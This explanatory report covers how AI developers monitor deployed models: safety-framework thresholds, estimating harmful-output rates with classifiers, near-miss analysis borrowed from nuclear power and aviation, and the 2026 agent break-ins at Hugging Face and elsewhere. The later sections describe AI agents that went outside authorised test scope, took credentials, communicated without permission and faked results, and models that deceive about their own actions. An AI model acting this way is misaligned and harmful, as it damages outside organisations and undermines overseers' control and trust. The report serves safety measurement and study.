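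OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions are in effect defeaters, and each could have an indicator. OpenAI also lists its tools for monitoring after launch (classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations), but its commitments on risk and mitigation set no limit on what those tools may find. In August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

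In version 3.0 of its framework, current in December 2025, Google DeepMind says it may update its safety cases and safeguards if post-release monitoring makes this necessary, as Stelling and colleagues report. It sets no numerical threshold for an update, so the decision depends on the company's judgement at the time.

### European duties and American guidance

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR wrote its example framework largely from the code's chapter on safety and security. In that framework, the developer monitors four things after release:

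- the model's capabilities
- its propensities, such as a tendency to deceive
- its affordances, meaning circumstances such as the tools it can use, how many people use it and how closely anyone oversees it
- its effects

Independent evaluators get access to the most capable versions of the model, including versions with minimal safeguards. The developer repeats its full risk assessment after any material change, including a change in the assumptions behind its decision to accept the risk. For its most capable model on the market, it repeats the assessment at least every six months.

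In METR's version, the six-monthly assessment isn't required if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, so a company with frequent releases might rarely have to do one. Each new model still needs a full assessment before release, unless it qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. But nobody would have to check how well the previous assessment had predicted events.

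The code is also less specific than UL 4600 about thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the code's requirement for measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Developers must define the tiers by capabilities and may add other metrics, so they can meet the requirement with test results alone.

In the United States, work on monitoring is at an earlier stage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards institute NIST, held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. It proposes categories of monitoring, describes the gaps and open questions in each, and quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods. The difficulties listed in a summary by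 the consultancy iason include unreliable data on correct answers, logs scattered across systems, and a lack of meaningful metrics for effects on society. A developer can check its own plans against such a list but still has to work out the thresholds.

### Whether AI or the safety cases are to blame

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, attribute much of the difficulty to how AI researchers write safety cases. In aviation, engineers start a safety case early in development and continue it until the system is retired. For advanced AI, researchers mostly use safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to release because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe because of many careful engineering decisions, not because it didn't crash in tests. Their own outline of a safety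 case covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each.

Their criticism matters for indicators because an argument written only for release day may contain no claims about later events for an indicator to check. Lee and colleagues attribute the problem more to the technology. They argue that traditional methods assume stable designs and predictable behaviour, although they accept that older safety cases already deal with probability and with drift in operation. Both groups want the argument to keep changing after release, and Lee and colleagues propose linking its claims to live metrics.

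Anthropic says in its policy that it avoids detailed thresholds because AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will then be enough. It admits that this flexibility has a drawback, because companies may have very different ideas of a good assessment.

This is a good reason not to fix thresholds for capabilities that nobody has seen yet, but a weaker reason not to fix them for safeguards that are already running. Developers could set limits now for the share of agent activity under monitoring, the days needed to fix a jailbreak, and the share of outsiders' jailbreaks that the red team had already found, even if they later had to revise those limits. None of these measures depends on a definition of harm or a unit of exposure.

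The law may discourage developers from publishing such limits. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. The effect may be small, because $1 million is little to the largest developers and it is unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring every developer to report the same few measurements, so that precise frameworks would carry no more legal risk than vague ones.

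## How are rates of harmful use and harmful output estimated from deployment traffic?

Many of the claims a chatbot developer might make are about rates, such as how often the chatbot helps someone plan a crime. A popular chatbot handles billions of messages and people can read only a tiny share of them, so the developer estimates prevalence from a sample. Prevalence is the true share of messages, conversations or users that show a given kind of harm. The developer uses an automatic classifier for most of the review. Its errors matter because false alarms easily outnumber real cases when a harm occurs once in 10,000 messages.

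### One log, several rates

Suppose a chatbot gives 600 harmful answers in one week, spread across 200 conversations on 100 accounts that belong to 60 people.

| Unit | Total in the week | With harm | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 50 million | 600 | 12 |
| Conversations | 5 million | 200 | 40 |
| People | 1 million | 60 | 60 |
| Accounts | 1.1 million | 100 | 91 |

All four rates are correct. The message rate is the lowest because harmful answers cluster in a few conversations, and the account rate is the highest because people who misuse a chatbot often open several accounts. Which rate to use depends on the safety claim. The developer can only approximate the rate per person, however, because its logs record accounts rather than people.

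Rates per person also depend on the period. If the same 60 people come back every week, the yearly count is still 60, but if they are different people each week, it is 3,120. Converting a weekly share into a yearly one therefore requires knowing how many people return.

Whether errors are counted per claim or per answer can change which model looks better. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of o3's factual claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. But 22.0% of o3's answers contained at least one major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. This is probably because o3 made more claims per answer, so each answer had more chances to include a major error.

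### From a sample to a rate

Estimating a rate usually takes five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of messages.
2. Run a classifier over the sample.
3. Have people check some of the messages, to measure how often the classifier is wrong.
4. Correct the classifier's count for those errors.
5. Report the result as an interval.

Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful. The classifier flags 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which sounds accurate. In a sample of 10 million messages, it does this:

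```
Harmful messages:        1,000    flagged:     900
Harmless messages:   9,999,000    flagged:   9,999
                                  total:    10,899
```

Only 900 of the 10,899 flags are right, or about 8%. The flagged share of the sample is 0.109%, eleven times the true rate. Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they screen for a rare disease. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is and gave the adjustment that people now call the Rogan-Gladen formula:

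```
true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)
          = (0.10899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%)
          = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000
```

The formula gives the right answer only if the developer knows the false-flag rate almost exactly. If the people checking the classifier estimate that rate at 0.11% when it is actually 0.10%, the formula gives −0.1 per 10,000, which is impossible. If they estimate it at 0.09%, the result is 2.1 per 10,000, about double the true rate. Errors in the catch rate matter much less, since estimating it at 80% instead of 90% changes the result only from 1.0 to about 1.1 per 10,000.

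Measuring the false-flag rate to within 0.01 percentage points would require people to check about 384,000 harmless messages. Even then, the estimate could fall anywhere between zero and double the true rate.

Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for animal disease surveys, treats a negative estimate as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. A dashboard that rounds negative estimates up to zero would hide this warning and make the harm appear to be gone.

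The interval has to include uncertainty about the classifier as well as sampling error. *AuAu* (2026), a test of whether language models lean towards authoritarian views, does this by repeatedly resampling both the model's answers and the human labels used to measure the judge's errors. Without human labels, the data can't determine the rate, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains, but limits on the classifier's error rates still give a range. In the example, if the developer knows only that the false-flag rate is between 0.05% and 0.10% and the catch rate is at least 80%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 7.4 per 10,000. Asking the classifier the same question five times may not narrow the range, because it may make the same mistake every time.

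Language models used as classifiers can be far too sensitive. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), models often classified 60–70% of sentences as harmful when the true share was 10–40%. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of British police logs, found a similar excess that users could not have noticed from the model's output alone. Reliable totals required repeated runs, human review and statistical correction, so the model saved much less work than people had hoped.

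### Where the reviewers should look

A developer can do much better by changing which messages people check. In stratified sampling, it divides the traffic into groups (strata) by how suspicious they look, has people review a sample from each group, and weights the results by the size of the group:

```
rate = sum over groups of
       (group's share of traffic × harmful share found in its sample)
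```

In the example, reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,899 flagged messages and find 83 harmful ones, which implies about 900 harmful messages among all those flagged, plus or minus roughly 200. Reviewers would need to read a random sample of about 960,000 messages from all traffic to get a similar margin. The estimate also can't be negative, because it uses the share of flags that reviewers find correct and doesn't need the false-flag rate.

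The 100 harmful messages that the classifier missed are harder to find. Most classifiers give a score, so the developer can make a second group of unflagged messages that came close to being flagged. Suppose the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages contain 90 of the missed ones. Reviewers who read a sample of 5,000 from this group would find four or five, which is enough for a rough estimate of a small part of the total.

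That leaves 9.9 million messages with low scores. If reviewers read 10,000 of these and find nothing, there could still be almost 3,000 harmful messages in the group, three times the number in the whole sample. Reviewers' mistakes also matter most in this group. If a reviewer marks one harmless message as harmful, it counts as about 990 harmful messages after weighting, which doubles the estimate. A second person should therefore check every positive in the low-scoring group, though even experts often disagree. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses to people in mental distress agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

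Stratified sampling gives a good estimate of the harm that a classifier at least partly recognises. The developer has to argue separately that little harm gets a low score, for example by running the classifier on jailbroken conversations that outsiders have reported.

### What platforms and developers have published

Social media companies were publishing the prevalence of harmful content before chatbots became popular. In November 2020 Facebook reported that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views of content on its site. In April 2021 YouTube reported that videos breaking its rules had received 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views. Both companies estimated these rates by having people review a sample of views. Counting views makes sense for a post because a million people may see it, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so developers count messages or users.

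The best-known figures for a chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two rows correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The two suicide figures measure slightly different things, because the share of users covers only explicit signs and the share of messages also covers implicit ones.

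OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that small differences in measurement have a large effect on estimates of such rare events. It also accepted some false positives to catch enough real cases. It published no uncertainty intervals and no error rates for its classifiers, so outsiders can't correct the figures or tell how far off they might be.

These percentages describe the users' distress, which many of them would have felt without a chatbot. To check a safety case's claim that ChatGPT responds safely, OpenAI would need the share of those conversations in which ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI reported only that this share had fallen, by 65% for suicide and for psychosis or mania and by about 80% for emotional reliance. A 65% fall would leave 3.5% if the share had been 10%, and 14% if it had been 40%.

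OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports rates of deception, meaning answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. In conversations representative of real use, a monitor that read the models' written reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a labelled internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases.

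The 81% probably doesn't carry over to real traffic. If half the conversations in the dataset were deceptive, for example, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. It can't have done that in real traffic, because it flagged only 2.1% of that traffic in total. The system card doesn't report what share of the dataset was deceptive, so the share of flags in real traffic that were correct is unknown.

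Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report the fullest set of production rates so far in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used another model to grade about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They also tried to forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 by taking real conversations with the previous model, cutting each one off after a user's message, having GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and using the grader to count misbehaviour in the new replies.

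*Rates per 100,000 replies. The researchers fixed the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at its results.*

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
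| Presenting facts it doubts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the forecasts got the direction right for 84% of the rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. They were much less accurate about the level of the rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change was about as accurate overall, and the forecast for the calculator trick was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, some of which they have since fixed.

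In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI estimated before release that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000. If a safety case had used the forecast as its threshold, the indicator would have crossed it within weeks, although the rate had risen only 13% from the previous model. A threshold should therefore allow for the typical error of such forecasts, which were often wrong by a factor of two or more.

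Williams and colleagues also found that a typical rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. An increase after a release may therefore have little to do with the new model.

All these rates are the grader's raw output, without a Rogan-Gladen correction. If the grader wrongly flagged two replies per 100,000 for self-harm, more than half of the 3.7 flags per 100,000 would be false. If that false-flag rate stayed constant, it would also make changes look smaller. A doubling of the true rate from 1.7 to 3.4 would appear as a rise from 3.7 to 5.4, or 46%.

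System cards for agents have begun to include similar figures for internal use. In July 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reported that monitoring had caught attempts to get round safeguards or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That upper limit of 100 per million could still mean many incidents at a company whose agents work around the clock. In September, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence that Astra is better behaved than Sol, but it doesn't establish how often Astra misbehaves.

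### Measuring without reading private conversations

Having people check messages conflicts with users' privacy. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's system of the same name as a way to see broad patterns in millions of conversations without human reviewers reading them. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The system then groups similar summaries, discards small clusters and describes the rest. Another model scores each description for privacy.

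Discarding small clusters protects individuals' privacy but can hide rare harms. Suppose Clio analyses 100,000 conversations and drops clusters of fewer than 50. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about ten times, so it would not get its own cluster. Clio is therefore more useful for discovering unanticipated kinds of use than for estimating the rate of a rare one.

The protection is also incomplete, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that extracts private information from such summaries. Developers that want human labels can instead ask for consent. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, after automatically removing identifying details.

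Outside researchers can use public collections of conversations to roughly check a developer's figures. WildChat, for example, contains chats that people let researchers publish in exchange for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had recent models write new replies to 100,000 of these chats. The resulting rates differed from production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. That is surprisingly close for chats up to three years old.

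### Forecasting outputs that testing never produced

Even a sample of 100,000 conversations, the size OpenAI used in one study, can reliably catch only harms that occur at least 3 times in 100,000. A sample of a million would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, but a popular chatbot could produce that failure every day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of a small test. A chatbot's answers vary, so a request that it refuses 99 times may succeed on the hundredth. The researchers estimate the probability that each test request gets a harmful answer, even if the chatbot never gave one. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of requests grows.

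Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern. Suppose that a developer has tested 1,000 requests. The riskiest 1 in 100 have at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase, the forecast is:

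| Riskiest request among | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The first two rows are measured and the rest are extrapolated. This invented example uses two points to keep the arithmetic simple, but Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten highest-risk requests in the test.

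Tests of the extreme-value method on Claude models used up to 100,000 generated requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of about a factor of 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safe to release.

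Most of these tests measured the probability of one sentence or keyword, since calculating that takes little compute. A smaller test that repeatedly sampled whole answers also worked well, correctly predicting 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed more often than not.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and forecasting for a chatbot that receives a billion requests would require a much longer extrapolation. Their simulated attackers also didn't learn from failed attempts, as real attackers do. Finally, Jones and colleagues assume that future requests will resemble the test requests. A sudden change in how people use a model would break that assumption, which the forecasts in the GPT-5.4 study also depend on.

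The same measurement could serve as a leading indicator after release. A developer could regularly estimate the success probability of the riskiest requests in its recent traffic and raise an alarm when that probability passes, say, 1%, before the chatbot has given anyone a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring and note that it would reduce the problem of requests changing over time, because the developer would keep updating the data.

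### Traffic that the rates leave out

Each published rate covers only part of a model's use. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, software that calls OpenAI's models directly, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. Some business customers arrange for the developer to keep no record of their messages. An automatic classifier may still be able to screen those messages as they pass, but nobody can check its flags afterward and correct the count.

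Traffic that developers cannot sample may differ from the rest. Someone planning a crime has good reason to use a temporary chat or refuse permission for data use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer samples from 70% of its traffic and finds 10 harmful answers per million. If the rate in the other 30% is five times as high, the overall rate is 22 per million, more than double the sampled rate. Developers should therefore publish the share of traffic that each rate covers.

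People can also hide harmful use inside the traffic that the developer does sample. For example, somebody could split a dangerous project into twenty harmless-looking questions and spread them over several accounts. A classifier or human reviewer reading one message at a time would flag none of them. Finding such cases requires linking conversations and accounts, which makes it harder to protect privacy.

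A falling rate on one chatbot doesn't mean that there is less harm overall. If the developer improves its filters and the people they block switch to a model they can run on their own computers, the developer's rate falls but the harm continues elsewhere. A low rate also doesn't show that few people are harmed, because the logs don't record what users do with the answers.

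## Do near misses predict serious harm?

Serious harm, such as a fatal crash or a chatbot disaster, is usually too rare for counting it to give a timely warning. Near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are much more common. They are a useful indicator only if they have the same causes as the harm. Safety engineers call this assumption the common-cause hypothesis, and it holds for some near misses but not others.

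### Heinrich's triangle

The hypothesis goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. In 1931, after working with around 1,500 organisations, he concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents in which nobody was hurt, according to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*. He counted only accidents that damaged property as no-injury accidents, a narrower category than what most people now call near misses. He also held that minor and major accidents generally have the same causes. If he was right, a factory with 600 no-injury accidents should expect about two major injuries, and could prevent one by halving the no-injury accidents.

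Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original data are not available and his definitions of minor and major injury are unclear. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, safety consultant Judith Erickson said it was "questionable" to call his work research. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that the triangle does appear in other data, including the EU's accident statistics. But it would appear whatever the causes were, since most accidents of almost any kind end without a serious injury.

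Suppose a factory's yearly averages match Heinrich's ratio exactly (the split between causes is invented):

| Cause | No injury | Minor injury | Major injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and trips | 280 | 27 | 0.1 |
| Falls from height | 20 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Total | 300 | 29 | 1 |

Halving slips and trips would cut total accidents by 47% but major injuries by only 5%, so the total is a poor guide to major injuries. The managers would do better to count falls from height, including the harmless ones, although there are only about 23 a year. BP made the same mistake on a larger scale at Texas City when it relied on its injury rate to judge safety.

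### Precursors in nuclear power

A precursor is an event or condition that is part of a known path to serious harm. Analysts have to work out the path beforehand so they can say why the event matters and how close it came to causing harm.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed precursors since 1979. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that staff review operating events at American nuclear plants and rank them by the calculated probability of core damage. If something upset the reactor, such as a loss of power from the grid, they calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged, given everything else that was broken that day. If a safety system was only out of service, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A rise of at least one in a million makes the condition a precursor.

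Here is a simplified plant with two emergency diesel generators and invented numbers:

```
Grid power fails                       0.03 per year
× generator A fails                    0.05
× generator B fails                    0.05
× staff can't restore power in time    0.02
= core damage                          1.5 in a million per year
```

Generator A then breaks, and nobody notices for 73 days, a fifth of a year. During that time its failure probability is 1 instead of 0.05:

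```
With A broken:   0.2 × 0.03 × 1    × 0.05 × 0.02  =  6.0 in a million
Normally:        0.2 × 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02  =  0.3 in a million
Increase:                                            5.7 in a million
```

The broken generator is therefore a precursor, even though the grid never failed. If the grid had failed during those 73 days, the probability of core damage would have been 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 20,000 with both generators working.

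Unlike a plain count, the calculation gives more weight to worse events. In this plant, a ten-day outage would fall below the threshold, while a 195-day outage would raise the risk by about 15 in a million. The 195 days is how long an oil leak from a failed generator gasket lasted at the FitzPatrick plant, a case on NRC's list for 2024. The list also has two entries for one generator fault at Susquehanna, one for each of the plant's two reactors, so the number of precursors still depends on what the analysts count.

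The accuracy of the result depends on the model of the plant. The example assumes that the generators fail independently. If both had gaskets from the same bad batch, generator B might have had a 50% chance of failing, and the increase would have been about ten times as large. The calculated risk also leaves out any path to an accident that is missing from the model, however dangerous.

### Estimating crashes from traffic conflicts

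Traffic engineers can't list every path to a crash at a busy junction, but they can measure how close cars come to one. A common measure is the time between one car leaving a spot and another, on a crossing path, arriving there. A gap of zero is a collision. The engineers film the junction, count the small gaps and extrapolate:

| Gap | Times in four weeks | |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 seconds | 1,000 | observed |
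| Below 1.5 seconds | 100 | observed |
| Below 1 second | 10 | observed |
| Below 0.5 seconds | 1 | extrapolated |
| Zero (a crash) | 0.1 | extrapolated |

In this invented example, the junction should have about 1.3 crashes a year. Real analyses fit a curve from extreme-value theory, the same statistics that Jones and colleagues used for rare chatbot answers. The method estimates the ratio from each junction's own data, so it doesn't need a fixed one like Heinrich's. But the forecast is sensitive to the shape of the curve. If each of the last two steps cut the count by a factor of five instead of ten, the forecast would be about five crashes a year.

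In an early validation published in 2006, Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko estimated the number of right-angle crashes at 12 junctions with traffic lights and compared the estimates with each junction's crash history. At seven junctions, the estimate fell within the confidence interval calculated from past crashes. They called the results promising, but the short observation period made the estimates very imprecise, and they thought several weeks of observation would be necessary.

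The method assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same distribution as close calls. This is plausible for crashes in which a driver misjudges a gap and brakes late, but less so for those in which a driver falls asleep and never brakes, because such drivers may have few close calls before they crash.

The choice of measure also matters. Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at TRL, writes that driving has no widely accepted definition of a near miss and no agreed objective way to measure one. In *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues checked three measures against simulated trips. They knew how every car went on to move, so they could find the moment when a crash became unavoidable. A good measure should raise an alarm by then.

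All three measures missed a crash between two cars that moved into the same lane. Two of them also missed a crash caused by a car cutting in. One of these was time to collision, which left out the other car because it was still in the next lane. The third measure, which is calculated on the assumption that other drivers will do the worst possible thing, caught this crash but also raised a false alarm during harmless overtaking. These three scenarios were ones where such measures might fail, so they don't show how often the measures fail in ordinary traffic, but they do show that a log of near misses can omit the events just before a crash.

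### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly cleared the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

This near miss had the same cause as the later disaster, which one report to the right people might have prevented. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA has run the scheme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which removes names from the reports before analysing them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional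 violation if the person reported it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident.

NASA's reporting scheme works because people benefit from reporting and NASA has no power to punish anyone. The reports also include details that flight recorders don't capture, such as what a pilot misunderstood. NASA can then warn airlines about a confusing chart or a badly worded clearance.

The number of reports is a poor indicator, however, because it also depends on how willing people are to report, as it does with reports about a chatbot. Aviation reporting is good at finding causes, which can then be properly measured and used as indicators.

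### The agent break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The developers and a government institute published unusually full accounts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers break-ins by Claude models. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers the institute's own case.

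| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Attack at its height 11–13 July; first signs in May | From April; disclosed 30 July | 25–28 July |
| Count | About 700 agents in one attack | Three organisations, in 6 of 141,006 runs | 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs |
| Harm | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and some private data | Agents obtained credentials and access to several hundred database rows at one organisation; malicious code ran on 15 outside systems | None found |
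| What stopped it | Hugging Face's security team | One model stopped by itself; a website removed the malicious code; in the remaining case the models carried on | A volunteer refused malicious code; AISI ended all runs within an hour of an alert |
| How it came to light | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert of its own | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts because of OpenAI's disclosure | Security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers |

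The figure of 700 comes from METR and Redwood Research, which also counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages without permission (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when OpenAI got in touch (OpenAI, 2026). The break-ins were harmful in themselves, and the companies paused some of their work because of them, but nobody was injured. They were precursors relative to a disaster such as an attack on a hospital.

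The cases have several causes in common. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack were among them. In some of AISI's runs, mistakes in the instructions led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going outside the task. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began when the model couldn't reach its intended target. None of the three organisations had live monitoring that could stop the agents in time. The claim that these cases share causes is more specific than Heinrich's, and it suggests what to fix. The shared causes are not a complete explanation, because some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

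OpenAI also had a near miss that did predict the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. After an outage in early July, security staff closed the known gaps and testing resumed. The people leading that response didn't know what the other team had seen, just as the warnings about the two airliners never reached the people who needed them. By 8 July the agents were communicating again, and within days they were inside Hugging Face.

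### What an AI near-miss indicator would need

These accounts are good evidence about causes, but their counts can't yet serve as an indicator. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000, while AISI's ten in 122 is 8%, roughly 1,900 times as high. The rates differ because the two organisations counted different things, not because AISI's agents were 1,900 times as dangerous. Anthropic counted break-ins among all the runs where Claude could have reached the internet, whereas AISI counted both attempts and successes in one difficult test with the internet deliberately open. If AISI had counted only break-ins, its figure might have been close to zero.

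An agreed definition of a near miss would help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026, including faked results as well as escapes from test environments. One entry in the OECD's public incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers break-ins at three organisations. A usable definition might be any action by an agent on a system outside its authorised scope, whether or not it succeeds, with linked actions counted once. Under that definition, the Hugging Face attack is one event. Most of AISI's 19 actions also count as one event, because they came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

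The definition would also include minor events. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. This did little harm, but it happened because agents in a test could act on a real government website, and the same access could contribute to more serious harm.

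The denominator should be the number of agent runs under stated conditions, counted separately for each model. In AISI's tests, nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of bounds (21%), compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These figures need care because the runs weren't independent: some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind. Conditions matter at least as much as the model. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A rate from stripped-down tests is therefore a poor guide to the public product, though it is the right rate for a safety case about the tests.

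The count also depends on how thoroughly developers search. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, in a batch of transcripts that its first review had missed. Of the three organisations in the first review, the two that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. Developers should therefore publish the share of runs they reviewed along with the number of events.

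Analysts could use the nuclear method to judge how close each event came to serious harm. Suppose that a reviewer like the one in AISI's case would miss malicious code one time in ten, and that one in 100 attacks that get through would cause serious harm. The probability of serious harm in that case, given what happened, is then 1 in 1,000. At Hugging Face the break-in had already succeeded, so only the second number applies and the probability is 1 in 100.

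Both numbers are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on generators and pumps, but the agents chose targets based on where they thought useful information was. For now, it would be more honest to record which protections failed and which were still in place. AISI did part of this when it wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

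### Who has to report

Most reporting rules are triggered by harm. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report incidents that led, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights, within two to 15 days, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting*. Providers don't have to report near misses under this rule. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft guidance assumes one system and one failure, an assumption that would fit the Hugging Face attack badly.

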